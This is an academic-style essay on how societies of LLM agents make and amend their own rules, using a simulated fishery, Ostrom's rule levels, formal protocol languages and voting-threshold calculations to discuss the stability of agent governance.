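# How societies of AI agents change their own rules, and whether their governance stays stable

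## What counts as a constitution in a society of AI agents

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, uses tools and exchanges messages. An agent society is a group of such agents, possibly from different developers, that act repeatedly in a shared environment under shared rules. The agents might trade in the same market, divide up computing time, or run the heating and cooling of an office block. Because they use resources that can run out, someone has to set limits and be able to change them as conditions change. The constitution of an agent society is the set of higher-order rules that govern how it makes, changes and repeals its ordinary rules. Political scientists and economists developed most of these concepts for human groups, long before experiments with LLM agents were possible.

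Some researchers want to reserve the word "society" for groups larger than those in most of these experiments. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) require a large population of agents that interact over a long time under common rules, each with its own objectives and making its own decisions. They consider two or three agents haggling over prices too few, and they think nobody has yet built a valid agent society. The example below has five agents, and results from groups of that size are probably better evidence about committees than about populations.

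### A fishery with three levels of rules

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim in which five agents fish one lake. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately picks a catch, the program carries out all five choices at once and publishes them, and the agents then talk freely. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to the cap, but if the stock falls below five tons it collapses for good. With S tons in the lake and a total catch of H, the next month starts with

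min(100, 2(S − H))

tons. A full lake can therefore bear a catch of 50 tons a month, or ten tons per agent.

GovSim gives agents no procedure for making rules, but they can talk to each other, and sometimes they agree on a rule that way. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) includes a transcript in which four agents had caught 10 tons each and a fifth, Luke, had caught 20. One agent asked Luke why, the group went on to agree on a limit of 10 tons each, and nobody exceeded it the next month. The limit is an ordinary rule because it directs conduct.

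The agents did not agree on how to change the ceiling, and they may have needed to change it immediately. They had calculated it by assuming a full lake. If Luke's month began with 100 tons, the catch of 60 left 40, which doubles to 80, and 80 tons can sustain a catch of only 40. Someone should then propose a lower ceiling, and it matters who has to agree to it. Suppose the group adopts two more rules to deal with this.

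| What the rule settles | Rule in the fishery | Ostrom's name for the level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The catch limit | No agent catches more than ten tons a month. | Operational |
| How to set the catch limit | Any agent may propose a new limit after the harvest; three votes out of five adopt it. | Collective-choice |
| How to change the way of setting the limit | Four votes out of five, in two successive months, change the three-vote rule. | Constitutional-choice |

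The names in the right-hand column come from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how farmers, herders and fishers govern resources they share. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the commons*, defined operational rules as those that directly affect day-to-day decisions about when, where and how to take from the resource. Users, their officials or outside authorities make those rules by following collective-choice rules. Constitutional-choice rules determine who is eligible to take part and how the group crafts its collective-choice rules. Every change at one level happens inside rules that, for the time being, hold still at a deeper level. Changing the deeper ones usually costs more, which Ostrom thought helped members to form stable expectations of one another. (How high that cost should be is a separate problem.)

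Ostrom's constitutional level covers only the bottom row of the table. The broader usage covers the bottom two rows, because it counts whatever governs the making and changing of ordinary rules as a constitution. Both of those rows contain revision rules, which set who may propose a change, who decides, and by what majority or test.

The four-vote rule leads to a regress, because some further rule must govern changes to it, and another must govern changes to that rule. Critics had raised this point against institutional theorists, and Ostrom accepted that any analysis has to take some rules as given. But she replied that holding a rule fixed for analysis does not make it unchangeable, since people can choose to change it on another occasion. I think this reply works better for villagers than for software, where the regress stops at the code that the agents cannot edit.

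In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), for instance, agents in a version of this fishery can rewrite catch limits, penalties and even the membership list, but only the designer can change the majority-vote rule and the software that checks proposals.

### The word in law, economics and AI training

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) borrows only a structural idea from law, that some rules govern how other rules are made. Hardly anyone who writes about agent societies uses "constitution" in the lawyer's full sense of the founding law of a state.

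The economists' sense is closer to the fishery example. In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) treated constitutional decisions as the choice of rules, as distinct from choices within rules. The five agents choose a rule when they adopt the three-vote rule, and choose within it when they use it to set a limit of six tons. Agreement may be easier to reach on the rule, because agents that would quarrel over next month's catch can still accept a common way of voting if none of them knows which side of later votes it will be on. Buchanan's ideal, as Essential Scholars (2023) describe it, was unanimous agreement on rules under which later decisions could pass with less than unanimity. The argument depends on agents being uncertain about their future votes. An agent with standing instructions to take the largest possible catch can predict its votes quite well, and so has reason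 to bargain as hard over the voting rule as over the catch.

A third sense comes from Constitutional AI, a training method that researchers at the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. A model criticises and revises its own outputs against a list of principles written in ordinary language. Ghoroghi contrasts such a document, which shapes one model's dispositions during training, with a society's constitution, which determines what a mixed population of agents may do while they are running, whatever their dispositions. The two can work together. Five fishers trained to fish moderately might well leave more fish in the lake, but they would still lack a way to decide between a limit of ten tons and one of six.

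### Ghoroghi's four conditions

Ghoroghi, an engineer at Cardiff University, offers the most exact definition of the society-level sense. A constitution is a listed, machine-readable and enforceable set of higher-order rules that meet four conditions:

1. They bind every agent admitted to the society, whoever built it.
2. They govern how the society creates, amends and repeals lower-order rules.
3. They have entrenchment: amending them takes a more demanding procedure than an ordinary change of rule.
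4. Machinery distinct from the agents enforces them at run time.

The same paper gives the example of an office building on a hot afternoon. An ordinary rule keeps rooms between 21 and 26 degrees Celsius, and the tenants' agent may relax it by one degree if it logs its consent. An entrenched rule sets a ceiling of 28 degrees, and amending it requires notice, the consent of every class of party, and a human signature. The building operator's agent proposes to cut cooling in return for a payment from the electricity grid. A separate program, the verifier, tests the plan on a physical model of the building and predicts 27.5 degrees, with a margin of error of one degree. The worst case, 28.5 degrees, exceeds the ceiling, so the command never reaches the cooling plant. A milder plan, with a worst case of 27.9 degrees, goes through. The numbers are illustrative and nobody ran the system, so the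 example shows that the parts fit together but says little about how they would perform.

Besides procedures, a constitution can contain limits on what lower rules may permit, such as the 28-degree ceiling. The fishery could have a similar clause that no agent's catch limit may exceed a tenth of the current stock. Five agents would then take at most half the fish and the other half would double, so legal fishing could never shrink the stock, however the agents voted.

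The condition most open to dispute is that separate machinery must enforce the rules. Ostrom found that in long-lasting human commons, the guards were rarely outsiders, and the people directly involved always did some of the monitoring and enforcing. Under a strict reading of Ghoroghi's definition, many of those communities would have no constitution. Ghoroghi is strict because a fine works only on agents that value what it takes away, while a blocked command does no harm. This argument is persuasive for a cooling plant but less so for a market or a discussion forum, where there may be no physical point at which to block an action. The verifier can also be wrong, as Ghoroghi concedes, and then it needs governing too.

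It seems more useful to treat the second condition as what makes a rule constitutional, and the other three as measures of how firmly the constitution holds. On this reading, a fishery that decides everything by simple majority, including whether to keep that rule, has a constitution, but not an entrenched one.

### Cases on the border

A system prompt is the text that an operator places before an agent's conversations. If all five fishers receive the same prompt with a ten-ton limit in it, they share an ordinary rule, but they have no constitution unless the prompt also contains a way to change the limit. The operator does have one, because it has permission to edit the prompt. The prompt also reaches only the agents the operator gives it to. Piatti and colleagues tested something close to this by adding a newcomer to a group of four agents that had fished together for three months. The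 newcomer had instructions to maximise its own profit and had not seen the earlier exchanges. With GPT-4o, the best performer among the models they tried in 2024, the share of runs that lasted the full twelve months fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. Because the newcomer differed in both its goal and its knowledge of the group's history, the test cannot show which difference caused the drop. In at least one run the older members persuaded the newcomer to take smaller catches, but that does not guarantee they could persuade the next one.

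Ranking a list of plain-language rules by priority determines which rule wins when two conflict. The list can still lack entrenchment, which makes some rules harder to change than others, if one edit can delete the top rule as easily as the bottom one. It is then less like a constitution than it looks.

Such lists are also weak on enforcement. *Internal vs. External* (2026) uses "constitution" for any shared rulebook of this kind. One of its rulebooks, from a game in which players contribute to a common fund, includes automatic deductions from players who contribute too little. No program in the simulation makes the deductions; the agents read the rule and decide whether to comply. Ostrom would hardly have counted this as a rule, because she reserved the term for prescriptions that most of the people affected know about and expect others to monitor and sanction. McGinnis (2020), in *Updated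 Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, calls this the difference between rules on paper and rules in use. Under another rulebook in *Internal vs. External*, each player must spend one of its own tokens to punish anyone who contributed less than ten. If players do so, this is a rule in use, even though it fails Ghoroghi's test of separate machinery.

A platform's terms of service have several features of a constitution. They typically apply to every account, give the company the power to revise them, and are enforced by software that can suspend offenders. They are entrenched only if the company can't rewrite the clause on amendments as easily as the price list. Frey, Keegan and Krafft (2019), in *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions*, apply Ostrom's levels to Amazon and find a constitutional level in the internal research and review processes through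 which the company changes its marketplace, although they add that Amazon is no democracy. Agents trading on such a platform therefore live under a constitution, but they have no say in it. For them, it may as well be what Ostrom called "a single-tier world", in which they can choose only a strategy.

Drift is harder to classify. Suppose the fishers' limit stays at ten tons, but one agent starts taking eleven, nobody objects, and soon all five take eleven. The rule in use is now eleven tons, although the written limit is still ten. At that rate, a full lake falls to 90 tons, then 70, then 30, and the fourth month's fishing empties it. Frey and colleagues expect that a system without a formal process for changing its rules will either stay as it is or drift, and that the drift will mainly serve the most powerful. Drift can also happen where a formal process exists, since agents can have a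 voting procedure and neglect to use it. A verifier that blocks any agent's catch above ten tons would stop this drift, provided nobody quietly alters the verifier. Ghoroghi therefore wants the enforcement code under version control, with a record of every amendment.

### Stable in what sense

Suppose the lake holds 80 tons, as it did after Luke's 20-ton month, and each of the five agents takes exactly the ten tons the limit allows. The stock falls to 60, then to 20, and the next month the agents empty the lake. Nobody broke or changed a rule. This society has rule stability, which means that its rules seldom change, but not outcome stability, which would require it to keep producing acceptable results, such as survival, output and low conflict.

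Suppose the agents vote for a limit of six tons for one month only. They catch 30 tons, leave 50, and start the next month with a full lake and a limit of ten again. The rules have changed twice in two months, and the fish have survived.

Experiments mostly measure outcomes. Piatti and colleagues record how many months the fish stock lasts, how much of the possible catch the agents take, how equally they share it and how often they overfish. McGinnis's distinctions between stable, resilient and robust systems also concern outcomes, since they describe whether a system returns to its earlier state after a shock, stays in the same general region, or at least keeps functioning. None of these measures would show a change in who holds the power to amend the rules.

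A voting rule is self-maintaining if a society voting under that rule would reject every proposal to replace it. Suppose three votes out of five can change anything in the fishery, including the three-vote rule. Three agents fear that the catch limit will creep upwards, so they propose requiring four votes for every future change, and they win by three to two. The three-vote rule is therefore not self-maintaining, even though the catch limit is unchanged and the lake is still full. The new rule is safer from replacement because replacing it takes four votes, so its three supporters can block any alternative. The result could differ with other voters, so whether a rule is self-maintaining depends on the electorate as well as the rule.

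Ostrom used a looser standard from the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, under which an institution is essentially in equilibrium if its changes follow a plan for change that was part of it from the start. The three-to-two vote meets this standard because the agents followed their existing procedure. Ostrom had good reason to be lenient, because the communities she had in mind were all more than a century old and had revised their operational rules over time.

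A self-maintaining rule doesn't guarantee good results either. In the example of the lake with 80 tons, if any change to the limit or the voting rule required all five votes and Luke voted against everything, the unanimity rule would survive every challenge. The ten-ton limit would also stay in force, and the lake would run dry just as quickly as before.

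## How rules for changing rules are written into software

A program that runs votes in the fishery needs an exact account of what a proposal is, who may vote and what a successful vote changes. The smallest useful model has four parts: a set of agents, an environment, the current rules and a revision rule. In month t the lake holds S(t) tons, the agents fish, and the stock moves to its next value by the doubling formula. An agent then submits a proposal p(t), all five cast votes v(t), and the revision rule, written ρ, turns the current rules R(t) into next month's rules:

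R(t+1) = ρ(R(t), p(t), v(t))

Under the three-vote rule, R(t) holds a single number, the catch limit L(t), and ρ fits on one line:

L(t+1) = x if at least three of the five agents vote for a limit of x tons, and L(t) otherwise.

An amendment then proceeds as follows, starting in the month after Luke's large catch, when the lake holds 80 tons of fish and the limit is ten tons.

1. Each agent catches ten tons, which leaves 30.
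2. One agent proposes a limit of x = 6.
3. Three agents vote for it and two against. Three votes are enough, so L changes from 10 to 6.
4. The remaining 30 tons double to 60. The agents catch 30 under the new limit, the other 30 double to 60 again, and the stock holds at that level.

If one of the three supporters had voted no, the limit would have stayed at ten, and the agents would have emptied the lake within two months.

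To let the agents change the three-vote rule as well, the designer replaces the number three with a variable, q(t), and adds a line for it:

q(t+1) = y if at least four agents vote for a quota of y both this month and last month, and q(t) otherwise.

The limit and the quota now both vary with t, so the agents can change them. The four-vote requirement is fixed, which ends the regress of rules for changing rules. The two-month condition also means that the program must store last month's vote, because the rules in force alone no longer determine what the next vote can change.

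The model does not enforce the catch limit, L. The formula for the fish stock does not include L, so Luke can catch 20 tons when the limit is six unless the designer adds a check to the environment or a penalty afterwards.

The model also takes the set of agents as given, which is awkward when anyone can copy an agent. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, ran one simulated market under three sets of rules, with sixteen route-planning agents and an exact copy of each. The copies were independent suppliers in one run, licensed tools that added no new participants in another, and successors that shared their originals' duties in the third. The routes and completion times were identical in all three runs, but the market had 24 participants when the copies were licensed tools and 40 in the other two runs. Nobody could have worked out the number of participants from a log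 of technical events. The fishery would also need a rule on copies, since an agent that copied itself twice could pass any limit alone if its copies could vote.

### Dynamic protocols

Researchers built such systems well before language models could take part in them. An electronic institution is software that defines which roles agents can hold, which actions count and which norms apply. The agents typically have competing owners, and only an agent's owner can inspect how it works inside.

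*A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) describes how earlier designs changed norms while a system was running. In Bou and colleagues' design, "institutional agents" watch the members, learn which norms serve the institution's goals and enact them directly. Serban and Minsky worked on sending a new law to enforcement devices spread across a network. The devices can't all update at the same time, so for a while they enforce different versions. In the fishery, some agents might be fishing under a limit of ten tons and others under six.

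Artikis wanted any ordinary member to be able to start a change. The example is a shared processor that agents request and a chair assigns to one of them at a time. Artikis distinguishes between physical ability, institutional power and permission. Having institutional power means that an act counts: when the chair assigns the free processor to the best candidate, that candidate becomes its holder. The chair lacks permission to do this if the same candidate has had the last three turns. If the chair does it anyway, the assignment takes effect and the chair incurs a sanction. Artikis prefers this to blocking every forbidden act, on the grounds that rigid systems may discourage agents from joining and that blocking devices can fail. (Ghoroghi's design for the cooling plant takes the opposite view.)

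The changeable parts of a protocol are its "degrees of freedom", and everything else stays fixed. The processor example has three:

- how to pick the best candidate (four options, including first come, first served and a random draw);
- how many turns in a row one agent may have (three, six or nine);
- whether the holder may use the processor for anything, or only for the purpose stated in its request.

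That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 complete rulebooks. Sharing the processor is level 0. A vote at level 1 can replace the level 0 rulebook with another of the 24, and a vote at level 2 can change the majority that level 1 requires. Nothing can change level 2. The levels correspond to L, q and the fixed number four in the fishery. *Governing Governance* (2017) later presented a formal way to analyse institutions that govern the design and enactment of other institutions.

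One agent proposes a change and another must second it. If no agent objects, the change takes effect without a vote. If one objects, the agents hold a structured argument and then vote. Agents under sanction cannot vote.

Three tests also apply to proposals. An agent has no power to propose an inconsistent rulebook, such as one that gives priority to requests for a particular use and then lets the winner do something else. The other two tests affect only permission. The new rulebook must be close enough to the current one, by a measure of distance the designer chooses, because Artikis wanted change to be gradual. Its expected utility, which might depend on average waiting time, must also either reach a minimum or improve on that of the current rulebook. If the current rulebook itself falls below the minimum, agents are obliged to propose something better.

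Artikis describes a run, with six agents and a chair, in which these tests fail to stop a bad change. Agents 1, 2, 3 and 5 have asked for the processor, in that order, under first come, first served. Agents 3 and 5 would prefer a random draw, but level 1 requires a 75% majority. So agent 3 first proposes that level 1 should need only a simple majority, and this passes at level 2 by five votes to one. Agent 5 then proposes the random draw. The draw's expected utility is too low for the proposal to be permitted, so agent 5 loses its vote as a sanction. The proposal still passes by three votes to two, a margin that would have failed under the old rule. Agent 3 gets the processor, and agent 2 loses out despite having voted for the simple majority.

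The utility test correctly identified the random draw as a bad change, but failing it could only lead to a penalty for the proposer. A designer who wanted to stop such proposals could have made the test a condition of power, as Artikis did to prevent inconsistent rulebooks. Blocking proposals this way would depend heavily on the estimate of utility, which in this example comes from simple rules that Artikis wrote by hand.

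Artikis wrote all this in C+, a formal language for describing what each action causes. A description in C+ defines every possible state of the system and every step between states. A program called the Causal Calculator translates a question about those states into propositional logic and searches for a case that fits. Artikis used it to prove that an agent is never both obliged to propose a change and forbidden to do so, and that a valid declaration of a successful vote always changes the rules one level down. It can also report each agent's current powers, permissions and obligations during a run, and reveal badly chosen thresholds, since some settings would permit no change from most rulebooks.

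These proofs require the designer to know all the possible rulebooks in advance. The Causal Calculator also becomes inefficient on large systems. Artikis tried a faster alternative, a version of the Event Calculus, but it had no tools for proving properties.

### Ostrom's principles as axioms

The Event Calculus is a logic for working out what is true after a series of events. A fact holds at a given time if an earlier event started it and no event since has ended it. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012), in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, used it to formalise six of the eight principles that Ostrom had found in long-lasting commons:

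1. clear boundaries around who may use the resource;
2. allocation rules that suit local conditions;
3. participation in changing the rules by those they affect;
4. monitoring by members or by people accountable to them;
5. graduated sanctions;
6. cheap and fast resolution of conflicts.

The model satisfied the seventh principle, freedom from outside interference, only because it contained no outside authority. The paper left the eighth, nested institutions, for later work.

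Each principle becomes a set of conditions on powers, permissions and obligations. For Principle 3, an agent has the power to vote on an issue if the ballot is open, the agent is a member, and it has not yet voted. Suppose members currently receive resources in queue order. At time 1, the agent acting as head opens a ballot on the allocation method. Two members vote for rationing at times 2 and 3, and the head closes the ballot at time 4. Under the axioms, the head must now declare the result that follows from the votes and the counting method. At time 5, the head declares rationing the winner, and this declaration changes the allocation method from the queue to rationing.

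Agents can also change the counting method, by a vote that is counted under another, fixed method. The role of head is also fixed in this version, and Pitt and colleagues specified no constitutional-choice rules. Their simulations therefore test societies that can revise their ordinary rules but not the most basic rules for changing them.

The simulated pool held at most 10,000 units, and its refill rate changed every 50 steps. The simulation had 100 members and 20 outsiders, and half the outsiders took resources illicitly throughout. Members voted to allocate resources by queue when the pool was more than about three-quarters full and by rationing otherwise. Under the queue, members asked for about 4,500 units per step in total, while a low refill supplied at most 3,500. When Principle 3 was switched off, an external party chose the allocation method every 50 steps instead. Each setting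 was run 100 times.

| Principles in force | Members' behaviour | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, with frequent checks on outsiders | All comply | Pool exhausted at around step 140 |
| 1, with rare checks, and 2 | All comply | Pool exhausted at around step 140 |
| 1, with frequent checks, and 2 | All comply | A fifth of runs last more than twice as long |
| 1, with frequent checks, 2 and 3 | All comply | Every run reaches the end |
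| 1, with frequent checks, 2 and 3 | Half may overuse; some take too much by accident | Four-fifths of runs fail before step 140; the rest last little more than 300 steps |

Pitt and colleagues say Principle 3 succeeded because members could respond faster than an external party. The speed matters more here than the voting, because the external party used the same process to choose the method but chose only once every 50 steps, while the members voted at every step. An external party that chose at every step might have done just as well. The experiment is good evidence for frequent revision, but it doesn't show that those affected should do the revising.

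Principles 4 to 6 deal with the cheating in the last row. With monitoring alone, an agent is expelled the first time it is reported, even if it took too much by accident. Graduated sanctions suspend an offender for five steps, then ten, then fifteen, before expelling it, and the head can cancel a sanction on appeal if the agent has a clean record for 30 steps. Monitoring a tenth of the members also uses 500 units of the resource per step, a seventh of even the best low refill. Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for institutions of this kind to endure. This is a strong claim to base on one testbed, whose designers set the refill rates, how the cheats behave and how members vote.

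Pitt and colleagues rewrote the axioms in C++, an ordinary programming language, for the simulator instead of running them as logic. In *Social Deliberation vs. Social Contracts in Self-Governing Voluntary Organisations*, Scott, Mertzani and colleagues (2024) explain that simple versions of the Event Calculus had proved unsuitable for simulations with many agents or long histories. Changing a rule was also slow, because the program had to withdraw logical clauses and assert new ones. In their own scenario, agents share a bicycle with many seats and must repeatedly agree where to steer and how to divide what they find. Scott and colleagues store each rule as a matrix of numbers, with a label that marks it as mutable or immutable.

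Whether a rule is labelled mutable can matter a great deal. In *Constitutional Choice*, Pitt and Mertzani (2024) report an experiment in which two types of agent competed and the rule on citizenship was mutable, so one type could eliminate the other. When their numbers were equal, each type won about half the runs. With a split of 51 to 49, the larger type won 90% of runs under a quorum of 0.6 and 95% under 0.66, so the higher quorum evidently did not protect the minority. Pitt and Mertzani recommend keeping questions of citizenship separate from disputes over goods.

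### What language models changed

Artikis's agents could choose among 24 rulebooks, all written by the designer. An LLM agent can propose a rule that no programmer thought of, such as a ban on fishing in any month that starts with less than 50 tons of fish, and the other agents can understand and debate it.

Software still has to know what to do with such a proposal once it passes. One solution is a typed amendment, a form with fixed fields around free text. For the vote on six tons it might read:

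- **Operation:** modify (the alternatives are add and repeal)
- **Rule:** 1
- **New text:** No agent catches more than six tons a month.
- **Reason:** The lake will hold 60 tons next month and can bear a catch of 30.

An ordinary program can check that rule 1 exists, that the proposer has the right to change it, and that repealing it would not leave other rules referring to a rule that no longer exists. It can't check whether the new text is wise. Other agents can check the stated reason before they vote, and in this case the arithmetic is right. Some designs replace the free text with code, as in GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of the fishery in which the environment runs the laws that agents enact.

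Language models can also act as the legislature. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, built a simulated legal system in which models make the laws, judge cases and set penalties. At fixed intervals, the legislative module collects the agents' lawsuits, especially those in which the court found no applicable law. It assesses whether existing law protects the agents' interests well enough, then creates, changes or removes laws. In the formal model, ρ takes cases as input instead of proposals and votes. The agents can influence the law by suing, but they take no part in the decision.

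The main test simulated a company and three workers in an isolated town. The company tried to maximise its profit, while the workers cared about cash, wages, hours and safety. One language model, DeepSeek-Chat, made the agents' decisions and ran the legal system. Each simulation covered four months, and each setting had six runs.

The workers' welfare averaged 58.75, with a spread of 11.80, when there was no legal system. It averaged 67.52, with a spread of 7.21, under a legal system that began with no laws and added them as cases came in. Workers without law did slightly better at first, because strikes and sabotage won them concessions. But the company then tried to divide them by offering bonuses to individual workers, and in seven of the eight cases where it did this, fewer than two continued to protest. Under the evolving law, the legislature started to close loopholes in the second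 month and the company responded by looking for others, which Wang and colleagues call a "cat-and-mouse" dynamic.

The evidence for a benefit is fairly weak. If the spreads describe variation across the six runs, the difference in welfare is only about one and a half times its standard error. The comparison is also between evolving law and no law, so it doesn't test whether revising laws is better than starting with decent ones and leaving them alone.

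The corruption experiment shows more clearly what depends on ρ. In it, any ruling or legislative decision that favoured the workers had a 70% chance of being reversed. The workers' lawsuits fell from an average of 7 to 3.66, the company's rose from 0.83 to 4.33, and its exploitation of the workers grew worse. Because the experiment corrupted the courts and the legislature together, it's hard to say which did more damage.

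Wang and colleagues also tested a system that started with basic labour laws. Welfare averaged 74.72 when suing was free, and 69.63 when workers had to pay a fee and the court counted the lawsuit as absence from work. A legislature that learns from lawsuits would presumably also learn less when workers can't afford to sue, though the experiment didn't measure this.

These results may not carry over to other models. In a separate part of the study, Wang and colleagues compared simulated crime rates with official ones. The official assault rate in one developed country was 0.26%. Given the same scenario, Qwen2.5-72B produced a rate of 0.25% and Llama 3.3-70B produced 12%. A legislature that revises the law in response to agents' behavior could end up with quite different laws depending on which model plays the agents.

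### What a designer can check in logic, prose and code

Suppose the fishers adopt the clause that no agent may catch more than a tenth of the current stock, which should keep legal fishing from ever shrinking it. But the sentence does not specify when to measure the stock. Suppose that the programmer who turns it into code uses last month's opening figure by mistake, and every agent catches as much as the code allows:

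| Month | Fish at the start | Figure the code uses | Limit per agent | Total catch | Fish next month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | 8 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 6 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 4 | 20 | 0 |

The limit falls every month, as the voters would expect, and the lake is still empty after four.

**Code** lets the designer run a law before it takes effect, but trials cover only the situations that somebody thinks to try. A one-month trial of this law would miss the mistake that a four-month trial would expose. Once the law is in force, the program applies it to every agent in the same way. Nobody has to interpret it then, because the programmer already did so when deciding what "the stock" meant. Agents that voted on the English sentence may not know that the programmer had to make that choice.

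**Logic** allows a more thorough check. With the stock in whole tons, the designer can use a solver to search for any sequence of up to twelve months in which every agent obeys the law and the stock still falls below five tons. For the faulty version, it would find a sequence like the one in the table. For the correct version, it would find none, which would prove that obeying the law keeps the stock at five tons or more for that long. The proof depends on the designer's description of the world, so if the fish don't really double each month, it guarantees nothing about the lake. Pitt and colleagues similarly assume a monitor that never makes a mistake, and Artikis's protocol leaves whoever sets up the system to decide what counts as an "urgent" request. The method is also hard to use on a clause that an agent has just invented, because someone has to translate it into logic first, and the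 translation can contain the same mistake as the code.

Rules written in **prose** are the hardest to check in advance. A designer can validate the fields of a typed amendment, ask a model to look for contradictions, or try the rule out in a simulated society, but none of these gives a guarantee. Much of a rule's meaning remains open until someone applies it to a case. This is a risk if the judge is biased or inconsistent, and in the corruption experiment the judges consistently ruled for the company. It can also be a safeguard, because a sensible judge would notice that ten tons from a lake of 80 is more than a tenth, even if the program had allowed it.

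Combining the three seems more promising than using any one alone. Agents could debate and vote in prose, a program could enforce the result, and a solver could reject any law that would let agents who obey it empty the lake. The constitution would have to specify which version binds when the prose and the code disagree. If the code always binds, whoever translates the laws into code also helps make them.

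## How hard it should be to amend a constitution

In the fishery, changing the catch limit takes three votes out of five, and changing the three-vote rule takes four votes in two successive months. Those numbers were only illustrations. A designer choosing real ones faces a trade-off, because a higher threshold stops more bad changes but also holds up good ones.

### The threshold with the lowest total cost

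Buchanan and Tullock treated this trade-off as a problem for a single member of the group, who chooses a voting rule without knowing which proposals will come up later. Their argument, in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, goes as follows:

1. Group decisions cost a member something in two ways. External costs are the harm it expects from decisions that others take against its interests. Decision-making costs are the time and effort it spends on reaching agreement.
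2. External costs fall as the required number of votes rises. If any one fisher could change the catch limit, the others would expect many changes that hurt them. If two had to agree, there would be fewer. Under unanimity the cost is zero, because each member can block whatever would harm it.
3. Decision-making costs rise with the required number, and they rise steeply near unanimity. While three votes out of five are enough, the others can replace a member that asks too much for its vote. When all five votes are necessary, each member can hold out for most of the gain.
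4. The member should therefore choose the number of votes, k, that minimises C(k) + D(k), where C is the external cost and D the decision-making cost.

The best k depends on the kind of decision. Where a decision could take away someone's property, external costs stay high until almost everyone has to agree, so members will accept slow decisions in return for protection. The chapter's example is a zoning board that may need near-consensus among neighbouring owners before it changes the permitted use of a plot. Routine decisions can pass with fewer votes. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that it is rational to have a constitution, by which they mean more than one voting rule. They find nothing special about simple majority, and think its defenders should have to show that one of the two curves bends sharply at the halfway point. Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, points out that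 dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only decision-making costs counted.

In Buchanan and Tullock's account, unanimity has no external costs, even though a unanimity rule would have let Luke keep the ten-ton limit in force until the fish ran out. They count that kind of loss as a decision-making cost, a category that includes the agreements a group never reaches. In a fishery with a falling stock, this could easily be the largest cost of all.

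LLM agents can exchange proposals in seconds, so they probably need less time and effort to put together a majority than a village does. But under unanimity, an agent can hold out for a better deal just as well as a person can. The best threshold for amending a constitution may therefore be higher for agents than for a similar group of people, though still short of unanimity.

A group can also lower the external costs directly. According to the chapter, members have less to fear from rules that treat everyone alike, so they can accept a lower threshold for them. The fishery could require three votes for a limit that applies equally to all five agents, and more for a limit that singles one out.

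### Five agents that vote independently

Suppose each of the five agents approves a good amendment with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3, and that their votes are independent. If p is the probability that one agent approves, an amendment that needs k votes passes with probability

P(k) = Σ C(5, j) p^j (1 − p)^(5−j), summed from j = k to 5,

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j agents from five. The last two columns below assume that someone proposes the same amendment every month and that the agents consider it afresh each time. The average wait is then 1/P(k).

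| Votes needed | Good amendments that pass | Bad amendments that pass | Average wait for a good one | Average wait for a bad one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 84% | 16% | 1.2 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 53% | 3% | 1.9 months | 32 months |
| 5 | 17% | 0.2% | 5.9 months | 34 years |

Requiring four votes removes most of the bad amendments and adds less than a month to the average wait, but a month's delay can matter a great deal. In the lake that starts with 80 tons, a limit of six tons adopted after the first month's fishing holds the stock at 60. If the vote fails, the agents catch 50 tons, the remaining ten double to 20, and a limit of six would let them empty the lake. The highest limit that would hold the stock is then two tons. The six-ton limit therefore has to pass on the first vote, and it fails 16% of the time if three votes are required and 47% of the time if four are.

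A bad amendment is much more likely to pass if its proposer keeps resubmitting it. Over twelve monthly attempts, the probability that it passes at least once is 88% if three votes are required, 31% if four are and 3% if five are. A rule against resubmitting rejected proposals would give some of the same protection as a higher threshold, but it would also block good proposals that failed by bad luck.

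To choose between the thresholds, the designer has to compare the harm from passing a bad amendment, b, with the harm from rejecting a good one, g. Raising the threshold from three votes to four blocks the amendments that get exactly three votes, which are 13.2% of the bad ones and 30.9% of the good ones. If good and bad amendments are equally common, this is worthwhile only if b is more than 2.3 times g. Raising it from four votes to five blocks another 2.8% of the bad amendments and 36% of the good ones, which is worthwhile only if b is more than 12.7 times g.

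If adopting a bad amendment does as much harm as rejecting a good one, requiring three votes is better than requiring four. This doesn't favour simple majority in general, because the result assumes that agents recognise good and bad amendments equally well and that both kinds are equally common. If bad proposals were three times as common as good ones, requiring four votes would be better even if the two errors were equally harmful.

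The comparison also gives a reason to protect the voting rule more strongly than the catch limit. The agents can usually correct a bad limit at the next vote, unless the fish stock collapses first. A bad change to the voting rule can stop them from correcting anything, so b is larger for the voting rule.

### Copies that vote alike

Now suppose the five agents are copies that always vote the same way. A good amendment gets five votes with probability 0.7 and none otherwise, and a bad one gets five votes with probability 0.3. Requiring five votes instead of three then blocks no additional bad amendments, because 70% of good amendments and 30% of bad ones pass under either rule.

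Disciplined political parties can have much the same effect. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* notes that Mexico's PRI held a qualified majority before 1994 and could modify the constitution at will. *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments* says only that amendments can become more frequent and more significant when those who must agree have similar preferences.

Most real groups of agents will fall somewhere between independence and copying. A simple way to model this is to suppose that on a fraction c of proposals all five agents follow one shared judgement, and on the rest they judge independently. The chance of passing is then

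c·p + (1 − c)·P(k),

and c is also the correlation between any two agents' votes. With c = 0.5, three votes pass 77% of good amendments and 23% of bad ones, while five votes pass 43% and 15%. Unanimity now blocks almost half of the good amendments that three votes would have passed, and only about a third of the bad ones. However high the threshold, the share of bad amendments that pass cannot fall below 0.3c.

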